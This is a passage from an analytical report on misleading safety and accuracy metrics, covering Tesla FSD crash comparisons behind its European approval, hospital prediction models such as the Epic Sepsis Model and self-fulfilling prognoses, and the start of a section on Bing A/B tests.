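| Highways | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Main through roads | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Busier town roads | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Local access roads | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Over all roads, the rate of major collisions is 61% lower with FSD than with manual driving, but drivers use FSD disproportionately on highways, where crashes are rarest. Cars using FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles. Over the same mileage, manual driving would have produced about 969 at its overall rate, or about 752 at its separate rates for each type of road. Adjusting for road type therefore reduces the difference from 61% to 49%. Tesla makes this correction itself by reporting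 the results by road type.

Drivers can be just as selective about when they use FSD within one type of road. Tesla states that it could not control for traffic, weather, lighting or driving complexity, and that readers should treat its results as associations, not causal estimates. Koopman points to reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which also makes driving harder for people. Miles and crashes in glare would then be counted as manual driving.

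This could account for a large part of the remaining difference. Suppose, as an invented example, that cars crash five times as often in difficult conditions, and that these make up 20% of hand-driven miles but only 5% of FSD miles. With the crash rate in easy conditions set at 1, and no effect from FSD at all, the two rates are:

By hand: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8

FSD: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2

FSD would appear to cut crashes by a third. The five-second window probably explains less of the 49% difference. Removing the whole difference would require moving about 350 crashes from manual driving to FSD, almost doubling FSD's count of 382.

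Tesla also restricted the FSD group to cars with its newest computer, while the hand-driven group seems to include every Tesla with active safety features, some of them many years old. Owners who use FSD may also be different drivers from those who don't. In a separate study of lane changes, Tesla restricted both groups to cars with the newest computer and FSD enabled. It found 99% fewer minor collisions with FSD, with 8 in 163 million highway lane changes compared with 528 in 106 million by hand.

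Twyman's law, that unusual-looking figures are usually wrong, is a reason to doubt the lane-change figure, especially since minor collisions on highways fell by only 52% overall. FSD may help most with lane changes, but Tesla doesn't explain in its description of the study how it classifies a lane change that FSD begins and the driver finishes. If such a change counts as manual whenever the driver grabs the wheel to avoid a collision, FSD's worst lane changes are included in the manual group.

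Even a sound North American comparison would be incomplete evidence for the European decision. RDW states that US and European cars run different software and that the two versions of FSD are not comparable. The crash data in Tesla's evidence cover a very large mileage, but they come from a version that European drivers will not use.

### Test drivers, horns and indicators

Before the approval, no ordinary European owner had FSD, so Tesla used cars driven by its own trained operators. One study compares 248,875 miles they drove between June and September 2025 with about 4.5 billion miles that European owners drove manually. Tesla told the operators to intervene as little as possible, and argues that the results therefore show how FSD itself performs. This is partly right, because the software does more of the braking and steering when operators intervene less. But the study still compares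 trained employees at work with owners who may be late, tired or distracted.

Tesla had too few miles to compare crashes, so it used proxies, including how often drivers sounded the horn, which it treats as a sign of tense or aggressive driving. Off highways, the operators honked 87% less often than owners. Tesla acknowledges that FSD does not sound the horn by itself. Employees told to touch the controls as little as possible will presumably honk less, however the software drives.

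Tesla also counted indicator use and found 49% more signals per mile on non-highway roads in Europe. In North America, where ordinary owners used FSD, signals per mile fell by 0.6% on the same kinds of road. The European result may come from the routes, because a car that makes more turns per mile also signals more per mile. Measuring the share of turns and lane changes that drivers or FSD signalled would have avoided this problem.

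Hard braking is more closely related to safety. The operators' cars braked harder than 3 metres per second squared less often, by 69% off highways and 86% on them. Hard braking can come from following too closely or noticing a hazard late, so a fall is encouraging. But a car that fails to notice a pedestrian doesn't brake hard either, so a fall could reflect missed hazards as well as good anticipation.

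Activations of automatic emergency braking are probably the best of these proxies, since the system brakes only when a crash seems imminent. They can be checked against crashes using North American data. The table compares FSD with manual driving; the numbers in brackets show how many activations the European results are based on.

| Type of road | Emergency braking, North America | Major collisions, North America | Emergency braking, Europe (Tesla's operators) |
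|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 73% fewer | 45% fewer | 92% fewer (4) |
| Main through roads | 80% fewer | 69% fewer | 97.5% fewer (1) |
| Busier town roads | 81% fewer | 50% fewer | 70% fewer (27) |
| Local access roads | 84% fewer | 40% fewer | 4.5% more (37) |

In North America, emergency braking fell by a larger percentage than crashes on every type of road. Local access roads had the largest fall in braking and the smallest fall in crashes. An approver who took "84% fewer activations" to mean 84% fewer crashes would have expected twice the reduction that Tesla measured.

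In Europe the operators' cars did no better than owners' cars on local access roads. Tesla attributes this to the small mileage, about 54,000 miles, and to a change from version 13 to version 14 of the software during data collection. Both are reasonable cautions, but small numbers also weaken the favourable results, one of which rests on a single activation. Tesla's summary gives a reduction of 77% to 97% on the other roads, but its table shows 70% for busier town roads. Town and local roads matter particularly here because BMW and Ford already had approval for hands-free driving on European motorways.

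Tesla used another proxy, the speed of surrounding traffic, to defend driving above the speed limit. It examined 708 randomly chosen European samples in which FSD had exceeded the limit it detected, and found that in 98% of the high-speed cases the car went no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. Since every sample was a case of speeding, the result cannot show how often FSD speeds. Sweden's Transport Administration also wants to judge speed by the legal limit rather than by surrounding traffic. Claims Journal (2026) describes a letter in which the agency objected to automated systems that systematically exceed legal limits.

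### How many crash-free miles are enough

A test fleet may have no crashes only because it has not driven far enough to have one. If crashes are independent and happen at a constant rate, the expected number of crashes is the distance driven divided by the average distance between crashes, and the chance of seeing none is *e* to the power of minus that number.

The table shows how two hypothetical systems would probably do in a test. One is very safe, with one major crash per 5.5 million miles, and the other is much worse, with one per 660,000 miles. The safer system's rate is close to Tesla's North American figure from February 2026. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives that figure as 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one per 5.3 million.

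| Test distance | Expected crashes at one per 5.5m miles | Chance of none | Expected crashes at one per 660,000 miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 miles | 0.05 | 95% | 0.45 | 63% |
| 793,000 miles | 0.14 | 87% | 1.20 | 30% |
| 2 million miles | 0.36 | 70% | 3.03 | 5% |

After 300,000 miles, the most likely result is no crash with either system. The safe system crashes about one-eighth as often as the other, but a crash-free record is only 1.5 times as likely with it. Someone who initially thought the car was equally likely to have either system should therefore be about 60% confident that it has the safe one.

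Tesla's full European test programme was larger, covering more than 793,000 miles in eight countries with no major or minor collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". That wording leaves out collisions that Tesla blamed on something else, whereas its fleet statistics count crashes regardless of fault. Even if there were no collisions of any kind, this mileage would rule out, with 95% confidence, only major-crash rates higher than about one per 265,000 miles, well over twice the rate assumed for the worse system. To rule out a rate of one crash per 660,000 miles with the same confidence, Tesla would need about two million crash-free miles.

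Less severe events and set tasks provide more information per mile than crashes do. Tesla also drove fixed routes in six European cities and scored over 230,000 encounters with features such as traffic lights and crossings. It reports no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99%. At roundabouts the rate was 98.9% over 6,974 tests, or about one failure in 90. Such results can show an approver the software's weaknesses long before crash statistics could. But converting them into a crash rate would require knowing how often a failure leads to a crash when an ordinary driver is supervising.

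### What European owners have added

Ordinary European owners have been using FSD since April, so Tesla no longer has to compare its own staff with customers. EVWire (2026), an electric-car news site, reports Tesla's July figures for non-highway roads. There were six collisions in 23.8 million km with FSD and 368 in 514.5 million km driven by hand. The rate by hand is 2.8 times the rate with FSD, but with only six FSD collisions, a rough 95% interval for that ratio runs from 1.3 to 6.4.

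In a later update covering all roads, EVWire reports 12 collisions in 102.1 million km with FSD and 627 in 1,295.7 million km of manual driving. The collision rate was therefore 4.1 times as high in manual driving, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3 to 7.3. Tesla's earlier ratio for all roads, based on 65 million km, was 5.2, so the estimate fell noticeably as the mileage grew. If Europeans, like North Americans, use FSD mostly on highways, part of the difference comes from the type of road. As in North America, owners also decide when to switch the system on, which could also affect the ratio.

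This is still better evidence than the operators' miles, because it covers European roads, the European version and ordinary customers. It could not have supported the decision in April, but national experts can consider it before they vote. The most useful addition would be the same counts broken down by road type, weather and time of day, ideally with hand-driven miles from the same cars.

### RDW's defence, and what it has not published

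RDW told Reuters that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and does its own tests and analyses. It didn't say whether it had assessed Tesla's US figures. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a debate in the Dutch parliament in June, describes more than 1,000 test runs of its own and over 3,000 hours of testing. The tests took place on tracks and public roads, in busy towns and in extreme weather.

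Tests of this kind can show whether the car gives way at a crossing and whether its cabin camera detects a driver looking away, which crash rates cannot. They also require far fewer miles, because testers can create a dangerous situation instead of waiting for one. If RDW's approval is based mainly on such tests, the flaws in the American comparison do little to undermine it.

Besides its own results, RDW used data from 1.8 million km that cars had driven in Europe with FSD, and compared test vehicles with recent Teslas without it. RDW says that it checked whether Tesla's data were complete and accurate, and that its own experts reviewed the statistical analysis. Tesla says that the two spent several months auditing its crash data. An audit can establish that the events and miles are correct, but it does not remove the difference between trained operators and ordinary owners. RDW may have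 adjusted for that difference, but it has not published the analysis.

RDW has not published its test results either, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during an approval. Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* quotes RDW's general manager as saying, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively". Six days after the approval, ETSC sent RDW a list of questions about it. Without the results, outsiders cannot judge how hard the tests were, how often FSD failed them, what RDW required for a pass, or whether Tesla changed the software after a failure and retook the test. They also can't tell how much the crash comparison influenced the decision.

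RDW has also changed its description of the result. In April it called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict monitoring of the driver. In its explanation after the June debate, RDW changed this to "at least as safe as". RDW did not claim in either version that FSD is safer than driving by hand, yet the only data comparison it describes is with Teslas that lack the system.

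In the same explanation, RDW reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". Tesla's later European rate of 12 collisions in 102.1 million km implies about three collisions over that distance, with about a 6% chance of none. The Dutch drivers may have been lucky, or RDW may regard only some collisions as relevant. RDW does not define "relevant" or make clear whether FSD was on for all 24 million km.

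The US figures may have influenced other decisions even if they did not influence RDW's. A Greek regulator cited data from across the Atlantic that showed a very significant drop in accidents when he explained his country's plan to allow FSD. The ministry would not tell Reuters whether the data were Tesla's. Swedish officials said they look beyond headline figures, and a Norwegian official told Tesla enthusiasts that the company's own figures are hard to relate to official accident statistics.

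### Waymo's crash-rate studies and the RAVE checklist

Waymo, which runs taxis without a human driver, has published crash comparisons that avoid some of Tesla's problems. Lin and colleagues describe one that covers 7.14 million miles with no one at the wheel. In it, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes per mile with benchmarks they had built for human drivers. No driver decided when to switch the system on. No one could take over just before a crash either, so the comparison didn't need a five-second window.

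Koopman, writing in November 2025, cites a more recent claim by Waymo of 79% fewer airbag crashes than its human benchmark, and considers it much more nuanced than Tesla's claim. Waymo's 79% still isn't comparable with Tesla's 40% to 69%. Tesla's crash rate reflects both the software and the person supervising it. The benchmarks also differ, because Waymo compares its cars with human drivers generally and Tesla compares its cars with people driving recent Teslas.

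The RAVE checklist is a set of recommendations for retrospective studies of automated cars' crash rates. As Lin and colleagues summarise it, such a study should count the same kind of crash in both groups it compares and match those crashes to the right mileage. It should also account for location, road type, driving conditions and the conditions the system is designed for. Tesla's comparison with the US average does not count the same kind of crash in both groups. Its comparison with hand-driven Teslas does, and it separates road types, but it does not account for weather, light or traffic. The study with trained operators was conducted in Europe, but its drivers are not representative of ordinary drivers.

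Following the checklist would not remove every limitation of Waymo's comparison either. The company chooses where its taxis operate, so a human benchmark for a whole city may include streets or weather that the taxis avoid. The distance driven also limits what the study can detect. At one airbag crash per 660,000 miles, human drivers would have about 11 in 7.14 million miles. That is enough to reveal a large difference in airbag crashes, but Lin and colleagues estimate that severe outcomes would require hundreds of millions of miles.

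Waymo itself holds the detailed mileage data that its comparison requires. Lin and colleagues don't see this as a reason to reject such a study, since outsiders with only public crash reports could not have done it. They ask for open methods and independent replication where possible. Replication is difficult in the United States because NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require companies to submit their mileage. Markey and Blumenthal have asked the agency to require this, and to make companies disclose the data and methods behind their public safety claims.

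Collecting more miles also takes time, and companies usually update their software in the meantime. The total then combines several versions, and a good average may hide that a recent version is worse. Tesla's European data mix versions 13 and 14, and any Waymo total that spans updates has the same weakness. Reporting crashes and miles separately for each version could reveal the difference, but each version would have fewer miles, probably too few to compare versions on rare crashes.

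## Hospital prediction models: changed record software and a mistimed sepsis alert

Hospitals usually judge a prediction model by how well its scores match what later happened to patients, often summarized in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a model that predicts death, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random scores have an AUROC of 0.5.

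The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. It does not show how many alerts are false, whether an alert comes early enough to help, or whether patients do better when doctors use the model.

### New codes for the same heartbeats

MIMIC-III is a database of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 2001 to 2012. Researchers often use it as a benchmark for prediction models. To protect privacy, the public version shifts each patient's dates by a random amount into the years 2100 to 2200. Most researchers therefore can't sort the records by year, so they split them at random into training and test sets.

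In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, Philips CareVue, with MetaVision. The new system used different codes for the same measurements. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model that treats each code as a separate input would treat heart rates recorded before and after the switch as unrelated measurements, even though only the coding had changed.

A random split hides this problem because it puts records from both systems into the training set. The model learns what item 211 means from the older records and what item 220045 means from the newer ones, so its training covers the codes used for every test patient. A hospital using such a model in 2008 would have trained it only on the old codes, and after the switch most of the measurements the model relied on would have appeared to be missing.

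For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained permission to see the real year of each record. They used 21,877 intensive-care stays, 7.4% of which ended in death, to train and test models that predicted from the first 24 hours whether the patient would die in intensive care. They tested the models on each year from 2003 onward, after training them on all earlier years. The table shows the results for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

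| Inputs to the model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, average of yearly tests | Largest fall after the first yearly test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate measurement codes | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| 68 groups of codes with the same clinical meaning | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.06 |

With separate codes, the random split overstated the average AUROC by only about 0.05. Around the change of system, however, the AUROC fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year. Someone deciding in 2007 whether to rely on the model would have needed to know about that fall, which neither the random split nor the average shows.

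The random forest fell the most, but two types of neural network also fell, by 0.22 and 0.18. Retraining every year on the whole history did not quickly solve the problem, probably because old records still far outnumbered new ones. Only one of the networks began to recover, after about two years of new data.

People with clinical knowledge made the 68 groups by putting together codes for the same thing, converting their values to the same units and averaging them. The two heart-rate codes became one input, and so did three ways of measuring blood glucose. The model's inputs kept their meaning when the record system changed. Grouping also helped with a second task, predicting which patients would stay more than three days. It reduced the random forest's largest fall on that task from 0.10 to 0.03.

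Automatic methods worked less well. Statistically compressing the 181 inputs gave even lower accuracy in the yearly tests than leaving them separate. Matching codes by their written descriptions helped some models but not others.

These results come from one hospital and one unusually abrupt change. People who already knew both sets of codes also had to make the groups by hand for this database. A hospital can make such groups when it changes systems, but only if whoever plans the change tells the people responsible for the model.

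### The Epic Sepsis Model and its first large outside test

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Early antibiotics and fluids can save lives. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, offers a model that gives each patient a sepsis score between 0 and 100 and updates it several times an hour. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the first version with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

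Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for this version. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. They counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis, which they defined mainly from clinical signs. The table shows how the score would have sorted these stays at an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range. Any counts they did not report directly are calculated from those they did.

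| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while flagging 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors had already given many of the flagged patients with sepsis timely antibiotics. Only 183 flagged patients, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. An alert could have made the most difference for these patients.

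Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Billing codes describe a whole hospital stay and are a poor guide to when sepsis began. A test that relies on them may therefore count scores as correct even when they came too late to serve as a warning.

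Epic replied that its customers can see the model's formula and inputs, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports. Hospitals can use these to inspect the model, but not to tell how accurate it is at a particular hospital. Epic also argued that a higher alert threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would produce fewer alerts but miss more than 67% of sepsis cases. It would not change the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

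### Scores that follow the doctors' orders

A model's score can rise before the formal onset of sepsis without giving doctors new information. In an invented example, a patient's score is 3 at 9:00. At 10:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so at 10:20 the score rises to 8 and triggers an alert. At 11:00 the patient's test results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. An ordinary evaluation would count this as a correct prediction 40 minutes ahead, although the doctor had already acted.

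Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that a doctor suspected sepsis. Lactate builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

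They then tested the same scores with three different cut-off times. The last two columns use the alert threshold of 6.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

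With the strictest cut-off, about 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, the same as among all patients, so an alert issued before doctors had begun to act gave them essentially no information about who would develop sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that the model looked accurate when the evaluation included scores from after the tests and treatments, but by then clinicians already suspected sepsis.

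Excluding scores made after blood-culture orders lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, while excluding scores made after fluid orders lowered it only to 0.61. Doctors often order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis but give fluids for many other reasons, so this difference fits the explanation that the score follows doctors' suspicions.

But the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is also partly due to the earlier cut-off, which leaves the model with less information. At the time of the first relevant order, sepsis patients' records contained a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 when the patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This roughly suggests that 0.09 of the Epic model's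 0.15 fall would have occurred even if it had not used doctors' orders, and that the other 0.06 comes from using them.

The method of scoring may also have affected all three results. For each stay, the researchers used the highest score before the cut-off, so a longer period gave more chances of a high score. Patients with sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of 268 hours and the others for 86, which probably helped to raise the AUROC to 0.87 when all scores counted. The earlier cut-offs reversed this advantage, because half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while many patients without sepsis had scores over several days. That may be why the last AUROC was slightly below 0.5.

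The first version may have failed because it copied doctors or because it had too little data. Neither explanation makes it more useful as an early warning, but the difference matters for repairing the model, since removing antibiotics from its inputs would address only the copying.

In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson responded to the 2024 study by saying that several organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published positive effects on patients. A model with a poor AUROC can still help patients, because an alert may prompt a nurse to check someone whom nobody had examined for hours. But if a hospital introduces the alert together with staff training and a new sepsis protocol, the alert's effect is confounded with theirs. The evidence is also mixed, since Kamran and colleagues cite an evaluation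 in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used the model.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using one weighted formula, and hospitals can adjust it with their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. In Epic's own tests, the new version had AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.86.

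The researchers evaluated the model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. They also repeated the earlier check, counting only scores from before the doctors' first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. The last two columns of the table use a threshold at which the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases. The lead time covers only the cases it flagged correctly.

| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before doctors' first order | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | Median lead time over doctors |
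|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

The first version, running silently on the same patients, had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version did better at every site, and the shared patients make this good evidence of a real improvement. The new version's AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90 are not directly comparable with the old 0.47, because the 2024 study covered only patients admitted to hospital, while this one also included people who visited the emergency department and went home.

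That difference can change an AUROC a great deal, because it is easy to rank someone with a sprained ankle below a patient with sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, without showing the scores to clinicians. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. About 68% of all the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and those patients helped to raise the overall figure.

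The result also depended on the definition of sepsis. It was 0.89 for Sepsis-3 (the definition Epic uses to train the model), 0.94 for the one used in US hospital quality reports, and 0.85 for the one the US public-health agency uses to track sepsis. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. A hospital therefore has to choose a definition of sepsis before it can judge whether the model will work for its patients.

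Dutta and colleagues also applied Kamran's check, counting only scores from before the orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall. This is little evidence that the new version's scores no longer follow doctors' actions, and its inputs still include medication. The study dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from cultures or antibiotics, so the ordinary test had already excluded most of the scores that the stricter check was meant to remove, and the check could hardly have changed the result.

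Lactate orders are not part of that definition, so they provide a more independent check. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It is unclear how much of this drop occurred because the model had been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A second measure, which reflects how many of the flagged patients really have sepsis, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. That usually happens when sepsis is more common in the group, so the check may have changed which patients were compared as well as which scores counted.

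The definition also affects the results from the four health systems. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection, which the researchers identified from cultures and antibiotics. The formal onset is therefore often close to the time when doctors act, so moving the cut-off from onset to that time excludes few scores. The lead times in the table are more informative because they show that the new version flagged some patients hours before any relevant order, though they cover only the cases it detected.

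*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases and recommended starting antibiotics, on average, 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Clinicians reading a case description in a survey about treatment may suspect sepsis sooner than a doctor with many patients would. Even so, a model trained to predict the Sepsis-3 onset may alert doctors later than many of them would want to start treatment, even if the alert comes a few hours before onset.

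The evaluation at the four systems also excluded some sepsis patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour without a blood count. The reported accuracy therefore does not apply to these patients, who became seriously ill very early and made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site.

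False alarms also remain common. At the four sites, 74% to 87% of flagged encounters did not involve sepsis. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts than expected or miss many more cases. The researchers recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients and suppress repeated alerts.

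The apparent burden on staff also depends on whether an evaluation counts patients or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that many evaluations use one summary score per patient, although clinicians see a stream of scores. At the four sites, staff would have had to investigate between 24 and 69 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within four hours.

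These studies support using the second version over the first if a hospital wants a sepsis score. They do not show that either version saves lives, because they measured how well each identified patients, not how the alerts affected patients' outcomes.

### Predictions that help to bring about the outcome

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, their decisions change what happens to patients, and those outcomes become the data for judging the model. This can mislead an approver even when the predictions come early and don't copy doctors. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients through the decisions it prompts while its AUROC stays the same or improves.

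Their main example concerns radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital wants to give it to fewer people. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and decides to treat only patients with a good chance of living another six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefit most.

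This example uses invented numbers to show what happens to the AUROC. Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 70 patients survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it.

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Slow-growing: died | Fast-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: died |
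|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model (everyone treated) | 70 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| After the model (only slow-growing tumours treated) | 70 | 30 | 20 | 80 |

The AUROC here is the probability that a patient who survived had a better predicted chance of survival than one who died. The model always gives patients with slow-growing tumours the better chance, so it ranks a pair correctly when the survivor had a slow-growing tumour and the other patient had a fast-growing one. A pair with the same kind of tumour is a tie and counts as half.

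Before: (70 × 60 + ½ × (70 × 30 + 40 × 60)) ÷ (110 × 90) = 6,450 ÷ 9,900 = 0.65

After: (70 × 80 + ½ × (70 × 30 + 20 × 80)) ÷ (90 × 110) = 7,450 ÷ 9,900 = 0.75

Twenty more patients died within six months, and the AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.75. The model's predictions about the fast group came true more often because the hospital withheld the treatment that would have kept some of those patients alive. If the hospital monitored only the AUROC, it would conclude that the model had improved.

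The same numbers can also make a good decision look bad. Suppose the hospital had previously treated nobody, so the lower row of survival figures applied. It then uses the model to find patients with fast-growing tumours and gives them radiotherapy. Survival in that group rises from 20 to 40, but the AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.65. If the hospital withdrew the model because of the lower AUROC, survival would fall back to 20.

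A rise in the AUROC can therefore mean that the model helped or harmed patients, depending on whom the hospital treated before, whom it treats now, and whether the model predicts a good or a bad outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list the possible combinations. In half of them, a higher AUROC after deployment means the model did harm. Their simulations also produced harmful cases with ordinary treatment effects, and the AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

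*Calibration* is another common measure of a prediction model. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. In the radiotherapy example, the model learned from past patients that 40% of the fast group survive. After the change in treatment only 20% do, so a calibration check would show that something had changed, but not why, because sicker patients could also have lowered the survival rate.

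The hospital might respond by retraining the model on the new data, a common remedy when predictions drift. The new model would be well calibrated again, correctly predicting 20% survival for the fast group. But that prediction would give the hospital an even stronger reason to withhold radiotherapy, so the harm would continue.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated on historical data and stays well calibrated after deployment, deploying it made no difference to outcomes. Either the treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom it had no effect. If doctors use a model to prevent deaths and succeed, fewer patients die than it predicted, so the model is no longer well calibrated. The result sounds paradoxical because good calibration before and after deployment seems to be what a hospital should want.

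The proofs assume a deliberately simple setting with only two groups of patients, a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, and a mix of patients that stays the same. Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions, so an approver can't use the list to tell from a change in AUROC whether patients benefited. The proofs show that good accuracy after deployment cannot by itself establish that a model is safe, but they don't show how often such harm occurs.

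The authors suggest that their result may help explain the poor AUROC in the 2021 test of Epic's model. If alerts led doctors to treat patients early and prevent sepsis, successful predictions would look like false alarms. This explanation doesn't fit the 2021 test well because, as Kamran and colleagues note, that test excluded hospital stays in which the model could have sent alerts. It could apply to evaluations where the alerts were live, including the evaluation of the model's second version at four health systems.

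Self-fulfilling predictions are a more serious danger where doctors use a poor prognosis as a reason to stop treatment. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses this danger for patients in a coma. If doctors withdraw life support because a test predicts a poor outcome, the patient dies and the prediction counts as correct. Some of those patients might have recovered, but the records can't show which ones, so any wrong predictions among them don't lower the test's measured accuracy.

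*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar risk with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might offer ECMO only to patients for whom a model predicts at least a 10% chance of survival, which could exclude people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. If ECMO later improved enough to help these patients, the hospital's data wouldn't show it, because none of them would be receiving it.

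To notice such harm, a hospital has to record how treatment changed after it introduced the model and how patients in each group fared, especially those who lost a treatment. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital would have seen the problem at once by counting survivors in the fast group. In practice, other treatments and the mix of patients change too, so van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly chooses which caregivers have access to the model.

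## Bing and GPT-4o: usage metrics that rose as the product got worse

Large websites routinely run the kind of randomised trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend for hospital models. Engineers call it an A/B test when it randomly assigns users to an old or a new version of a product. Random assignment largely rules out confounding, but the test shows only that the new version raised a metric. Someone still has to decide whether the increase is good. At Microsoft's search engine Bing and at OpenAI, important metrics rose when the product got worse.

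### Poor search results that brought in more money

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes an experiment at Bing in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, which implies that revenue per query rose by about 18% (1.30 ÷ 1.10). Microsoft's executives had set Bing two main long-term goals, a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, so the bug appeared to advance both.

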